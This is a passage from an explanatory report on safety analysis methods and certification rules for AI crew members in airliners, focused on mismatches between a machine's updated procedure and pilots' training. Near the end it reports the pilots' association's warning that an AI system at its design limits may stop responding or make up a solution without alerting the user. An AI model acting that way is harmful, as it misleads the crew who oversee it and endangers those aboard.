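The researchers found that operators sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, especially when they were changing roles. Alerts could overwhelm them. Operators were also unsure which sensors the drones would prioritise and whether a task would continue. This last problem resembles a version mismatch, because the operators' expectations differed from the machine's behaviour, though the researchers do not attribute it to an update. They recommend clearer displays of authority and task status, and training in coordination as well as technical skill.

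Stensrud and colleagues consider the analysis more complete than ad hoc methods could achieve, but they did not carry out an ad hoc analysis for comparison. The strength of their approach is that it starts from what real operators did. An airline could apply it to simulator sessions with an AI crew member, but only once there are sessions to observe. A search through combinations of commands can be done before then.

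STPA+, from Iowa State University, is meant for engineers who plan to verify a design with a formal model. Neogi and colleagues explain that if the model leaves out a dangerous scenario, verifying the design doesn't show that it is safe in that scenario. The researchers developed three methods, for scenarios that are missing because of wrong safety constraints, poorly constrained process models or inadequate controllers. The proofs about the Soar co-pilot, for example, would hold even for a pilot who answers every message from an outdated manual. For version mismatch, STPA+ would be useful if it led engineers to include in the model the edition each crew member has learned. They would still need another tool to check the model.

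In an even earlier approach, engineers sketch how a person and a machine make decisions before most of the system exists. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, start from a diagram with two decision loops side by side. In each loop, the member observes, orients itself, decides and acts, perhaps at a very different speed from the other. The analysis has five steps:

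1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine.
2. Mark every point where something passes between them.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each point.
4. Adapt those failures to the particular system.
5. Trace each one back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The example is an imaginary AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. It was inspired by an incident in December 2023 in which a busy controller missed an earlier chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency. One possible failure is a recommendation that takes too long to understand. After several of these, the controller might ignore the AI altogether or follow its recommendations without understanding them.

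Larwood and colleagues provide questions about the machine's accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness. Variability, for instance, concerns whether the same input always produces the same output. An analyst could answer the questions on all six for one release and still miss what changes in the next. They say the list is not exhaustive and invite others to extend it, so an analyst could easily add a question about differences between releases. They offer no fixed procedure for tracing failures, and the example does not describe a real system. The approach is quick enough to use on an early concept, but it depends even more on the analyst's imagination than STPA-Teaming does.

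The European project HAIKU, which ran from 2022 to 2025, used STPA in designing a cockpit assistant that helps pilots fly around bad weather or choose another airport. *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2024) describes how partners including Embraer and Thales developed it. They treated pilot and assistant as one system, so they could vary the roles of both, whereas a conventional design would treat the pilot as fixed. Pilot and assistant were to communicate through "operational intentions", meaning shared high-level goals rather than individual settings.

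The team drew an STPA control structure that expanded on Kopeikin's approach, and used it alongside simulations with people to look for hazardous scenarios. They expected the analysis to guide the design and supply material for later certification. In 2024 they were still completing the analysis and planned to evaluate the method by the end of the project. Exchanging intentions could help with version mismatch, because a pilot who hears the machine's plan can object before it acts. But two crew members can share the goal of going around safely and still disagree about who raises the gear.

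### What the results depend on

All these methods rely on the analyst to think of the right things. In the go-around example, the table has the same 16 combinations whether or not the analyst knows that pilots and machines can have different editions. The table identifies the dangerous combination, but a person has to explain it. Neogi and colleagues acknowledge that analysts still use rules of thumb to find new scenarios in STPA-Teaming, and say that a general template of the causal relationships would help.

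Thomas estimates that proper training in even the basic method takes about 40 hours of hands-on instruction, with extensive practice on real systems. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly to help new analysts who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Such a structure should make two analysts' results easier to compare, though a reviewer may miss a cause that falls outside it.

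The best evidence on whether STPA finds real problems comes from a study for the FAA, *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). About 20 experts from the FAA, other aviation authorities and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through standard safety assessments. They found real flaws that independent teams using the standard methods had missed. The experts learned what had gone wrong with the systems in service only after they had finished their analysis.

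Withholding the service history from the analysts was a good way to limit hindsight bias. Other results are weaker evidence. Most of the experts believed that STPA would catch the problems of the 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, but they gave this opinion after the accidents. Thomas is an author of the *STPA Handbook* and has an interest in the method's success. The exercises were small and did not cover a full certification project. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a team normally needs a qualified facilitator, typically with years of experience leading large STPA projects, and that success is limited without one.

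The study tested ordinary STPA, so its results may not extend to the versions for teams. It also measured how many flaws analysts found, rather than how many accidents were prevented. Finding a flaw prevents accidents only if engineers act on it and their remedy works, and fatal airliner accidents are so rare that a modest improvement would take many years to detect. STPA-Teaming has no service record because airlines do not yet fly with AI crew members. Researchers could still use the FAA study's design by hiding a mismatch, such as the swapped flaps and gear, in a simulated crew and counting how many analysts find it with each method.

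## What aircraft certification asks about crew and machine

Engineers can use STPA-Teaming to look for a mismatch between a pilot and a machine, but no certification rule requires it. Regulators approve an airliner's equipment, cockpit, pilot training and operating procedures separately, and the people who check one largely take the others as given.

### Four approvals

Section 25.1309 of both the US and European rules for airliners deals with equipment failure. The manufacturer has to show that the more harm a failure could do, the rarer it is, and that no single failure would be catastrophic. The usual limits are one "major" failure per 100,000 flight hours, one "hazardous" failure per ten million and one "catastrophic" failure per billion.

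Section 25.1302 requires the equipment pilots use to give them the controls and information they need, behave predictably, and let them step in and manage their own mistakes. The manufacturer must show this for qualified pilots trained on that equipment.

Other specialists decide what the training must contain. In the US, an FAA board does this for each aircraft type. In Europe, the manufacturer proposes a minimum course as part of its "operational suitability data", which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves. The authority that oversees an airline reviews that airline's operating procedures.

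| Approval | Main question | What the reviewers rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure (1309) | How likely and how serious is each failure? | Pilots respond as the engineers expect. |
| Usable controls (1302) | Can a trained crew operate the equipment safely? | The crew's training matches the equipment. |
| Pilot training | What must pilots learn? | The description of the aircraft is up to date. |
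| Operating procedures | Who does what, and when? | Every crew member has the current edition. |

The invented go-around example, in which an airline swaps who retracts the flaps and who raises the gear, could pass all four checks. The machine works, so there is no failure to assess. Test pilots who know the new procedure find the machine predictable. The course teaches the procedure correctly, and the procedure itself is safe. The danger exists only in the four days between the machine's update and the pilot's briefing.

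Two existing requirements narrow this gap. A European manufacturer that changes a design must consider whether the pilots' minimum course has to change too. Airlines must run a safety management system and use it to assess the hazards of a new system or procedure before introducing it. A careful assessor would notice the four days, but neither requirement specifically keeps a new version out of service until the pilots on duty have learned it.

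It's also unclear who would review a new procedure for an AI crew member. If regulators treated the procedure as software, it would need approval as part of the aircraft's design. If they treated it as data, like the navigation database, the airline could load it without a new design approval each time.

### The response that engineers expect

Manufacturers commonly follow ARP4761A, a safety assessment guide, to show that they comply with section 1309. SAE International, a standards body for the aerospace and car industries, published the guide in 2023. The process begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list each system's functions and how each could fail, with and without an alert. They then judge how each failure would affect the aircraft, the crew and the passengers in each phase of flight, and record how they expect the crew to respond.

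An invented entry for an AI crew member might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Lower the landing gear on the approach |
| Failure | The machine leaves the gear up and gives no alert |
| Expected crew response | The pilot notices and lowers the gear by hand, or goes around |
| Effect if the pilot responds this way | More work at a busy time |
| Classification | Major |

A failure with this classification is allowed to happen once in 100,000 hours. Suppose that one pilot in 20 has learned an older procedure and responds wrongly, with hazardous results. The hazardous outcome would then occur once in two million hours (0.00001 × 0.05 per hour), five times the limit for hazardous outcomes.

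The entry also covers only machine failures. An analyst may never write an entry for a machine that correctly leaves the wheels up under a new procedure, even though a pilot who missed the bulletin sees the wheels stay up in both cases.

S-18H, a group within the SAE committee responsible for ARP4761A, is working on how manufacturers should justify the crew responses they expect. The 737 MAX showed the need for this, because its crews did not react to MCAS as Boeing had assumed. To cover version mismatch, manufacturers would have to test how pilots who know only the AI's previous version respond to a failure, as well as how fully trained pilots do. They would also have to review the evidence after each update.

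### Europe's proposed rules for AI

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It wrote them in response to the European Union's AI Act and wants a framework that could eventually serve other fields of aviation.

EASA classifies AI by its relationship with the person using it. Level 1 systems assist a person, for instance by suggesting a route. Level 2 systems cooperate or collaborate with a person and can decide and act under that person's oversight. Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. An AI crew member that lowers the landing gear while a pilot supervises would be Level 2, but one that takes over from an incapacitated pilot might count as Level 3.

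The proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone website, the proposal also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. It therefore probably would not cover an AI crew member with full control of an airliner.

The article on human-centred design comes closest to addressing mismatched knowledge. According to 120magl's summary, it requires an AI system to explain its output to the user, support shared situational awareness between person and machine, and help them manage errors. An explanation could expose a mismatch, for example if the display gave the gear altitude together with the date of the revised procedure. But a machine could show its position, speed and plan and still operate as if the pilot knew the latest edition. Depending on how regulators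 interpret the article, shared awareness may or may not include which edition each of them is using.

EASA is stricter about changes to the machine. It said in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, that certified systems may not learn during operation. Developers must retrain the model offline and introduce the new version through "controlled and documented change processes". Organisations would also have to monitor performance in service. A machine that follows a new procedure correctly but keeps surprising its pilots would probably still perform well on such measures, unless organisations also recorded the surprises.

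In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) treats training as part of the human role, together with responsibility, alerts, override and recovery, and warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It adds that users need information about a system's purpose and limits. EASA suggests that regulators ask developers, among other things, whether the human role is realistic and how they will detect unexpected behaviour in service. None of the suggested questions is about whether pilots know what a new release has changed. Neither this paper nor 120magl's summary mentions a rule that ties updates to the machine to updates to the pilot's training.

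These rules are still a draft. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and build the framework into the regulations for each field of aviation. That proposal had not appeared by September either.

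The second proposal would be the natural place to add a link between the two updates, because EASA's terms of reference for this work list the aircrew regulation, which governs pilots' licences and training, among the rules affected. There is probably time to add such a link. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect any Level 2 system to be approved before 2035.

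In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened for comment a draft concept paper on more independent machines. The draft extends EASA's earlier guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It also covers operations in which the human user is elsewhere or not present at all. A remote supervisor would still need to know what the latest release does, but would have fewer chances to notice a change than a pilot in the cockpit.

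### The industry standard

Manufacturers also need an agreed way to show that a learned system is safe. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 that is writing a standard for this, ARP6983/ED-324. It gives guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, EUROCAE invited comments on the draft by mid-September (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and the committee told an FAA meeting that it aimed to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development.

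The committee is handling human factors in a separate report. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a list of the group's documents, gives target dates of the end of 2026 for that report and mid-2027 for supporting information on the main standard. The human factors report's title suggests that it will assess concerns, so it may not set requirements for shared awareness, user training or notice of changes. A standard for developing the machine can control only the machine's side of an update, because it does not govern what an airline tells its pilots.

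### The American approach

The FAA starts from individual projects, while EASA starts from general standards. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, compares the two from the point of view of manufacturers. It summarises the seven principles of the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety. One is to distinguish "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, and to start with learned AI. Another is to avoid treating AI as a person, because its designers are accountable for it. On that view, an AI crew member with an old procedure should be treated as somebody's failure to control a change, rather than as a colleague who missed a course.

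Collins provided an early test with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The company chose this function because little could go wrong. The pilot makes the decision, and the function needed only level D, the second lowest of five levels of rigour in aircraft development. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results. The FAA agreed on what evidence would be enough and recorded this in an "issue paper".

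Studying an altitude adviser is a sensible way to learn how to examine a neural network. Regulators can learn much less from it about crews, because a version mismatch would usually waste only some fuel. An AI crew member that shares the flying would raise problems that an altitude adviser does not.

The two regulators are closer in practice than in theory. EASA also deals with early projects individually, for instance through its *Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, which it drafted after receiving a proposal to build a neural network into an aircraft system. Both intend to begin with fixed models in less critical functions. Under EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, a change to the hardware or software that runs the model requires an impact analysis, and the earlier approval does not carry over automatically. The analysis identifies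 which technical objectives engineers must check again. With one more question, it could also identify which pilots need a briefing.

| | EASA's proposal and papers | FAA's roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Shared situational awareness | The AI system must support it. | No separate principle; section 1302 still applies. |
| User training | Part of the human role | Existing training approvals apply. |
| Change after approval | Offline retraining, documented changes and monitoring | Fixed models first, within existing certification processes |
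| Notice to users | Information on purpose and limits | Existing rules on manuals apply. |
| Link between machine and pilot updates | None that EASA has described | None among the seven principles |

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to use and certify such systems with confidence. Regulators may well want to resolve this technical uncertainty before they consider how airlines introduce new releases.

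### Europe's study of reduced crews

Airlines could have fewer pilots in the cockpit before they have anything like an AI crew member. Manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other sleeps. European rules require two pilots in all commercial jets and in other airliners with more than nine passenger seats. EASA therefore commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to study whether the proposed arrangement could be as safe as keeping two pilots in the cockpit.

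*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey and two simulator experiments. In the experiments, the resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and a briefing.

The first was the loss of cross-checking. In one scenario the pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected this only after the second pilot returned and they went through the decision together. The researchers thought that aircraft systems could check some predictable tasks, but that present technology could not check all tasks and decisions.

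A simulation study suggested that a pilot takes 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated. The sensors that the researchers reviewed were less accurate at detecting this than a human colleague, who can also ask questions.

Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, so waking the second pilot does not immediately solve either problem. The trial procedure barred a newly woken pilot from acting or taking part in decisions for 15 minutes. Most participants found this rule hard to follow, and some called it unrealistic, particularly when the resting pilot was the captain. Any safety assessment that relied on crews observing the 15-minute wait would therefore rest on a doubtful assumption.

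Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that such flights would be dangerous. The manufacturers had not supplied details of some of the systems they plan to use, so the researchers could not judge how well those would work, and one of the experiments had few participants. Even so, the burden of proof is on those who want to remove a safeguard, and the researchers had found no technical or procedural solution for cross-checking.

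The study showed how crews cope when one member's information is out of date, though it did not test an AI crew member or a version mismatch. Crews reported difficulty coming together again as a team after a pilot's rest was interrupted, and they had no specific procedure for briefing the returning pilot. The researchers recommend one, supported by displays that summarise what happened while that pilot was resting.

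EASA had postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 before the final report came out, as *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported in January 2025. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a separate part of the study, covers flights with only one pilot from start to finish.

### What each side wants

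The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, accepts AI as a source of analysis but wants humans to remain the "sole decision-making authority". It told Halldale that, with current technology, regulators should not grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work, and that AI must meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. It also warns that a system at the limits of its design may stop responding or make up a solution without alerting the user. After the reduced-crew study, FLYER reported the association's view that progress toward single-pilot airliners had stopped for the time being. The association's best argument is that pilots cross-check each other, since the study found nothing that fully replaces this.

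Manufacturers who want reduced crews point out that modern aircraft already largely fly themselves during cruise. Pilots are also sometimes alone at the controls today, for example while a colleague takes a permitted rest of up to 45 minutes. The case for longer periods alone is partly economic, but Rutten and colleagues expected little financial benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours. The argument for AI itself is stronger. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that machine learning can help with problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, such as perceiving the surroundings in poor visibility. They want the US and European rules to converge, or at least work side by side, so that manufacturers do not have to prove the same system safe in two different ways.

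Not every developer wants to give the machine authority. Kairós Aeroespacial, whose decision aid for crews was a finalist in an EASA competition in September 2026, said "the pilot remains the decision-maker", AVweb reported. That is close to what the pilots' association wants.

Regulators try to match the evidence they demand to the risk. EASA argues that some AI applications bring a safety benefit that conventional methods could not achieve, so refusing them all would mean losing that benefit. The FAA prefers to start with small steps, which limits the damage if an early judgement is wrong.

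None of these positions resolves how to handle a version mismatch, because either the pilot or the machine may have the outdated procedure. Regulators prefer fixed models, which make each release easier to test and describe, but the machine's behaviour then changes on a particular day, whether or not its pilots are ready.

The pilots' association might also object to a machine that checks pilots' training records before departure to see what they have read. The association wants the data that pilots generate to be protected from punitive or commercial use, and used only with their collective consent. Airlines would probably have to negotiate an agreement on data use before pilots accepted such a machine.
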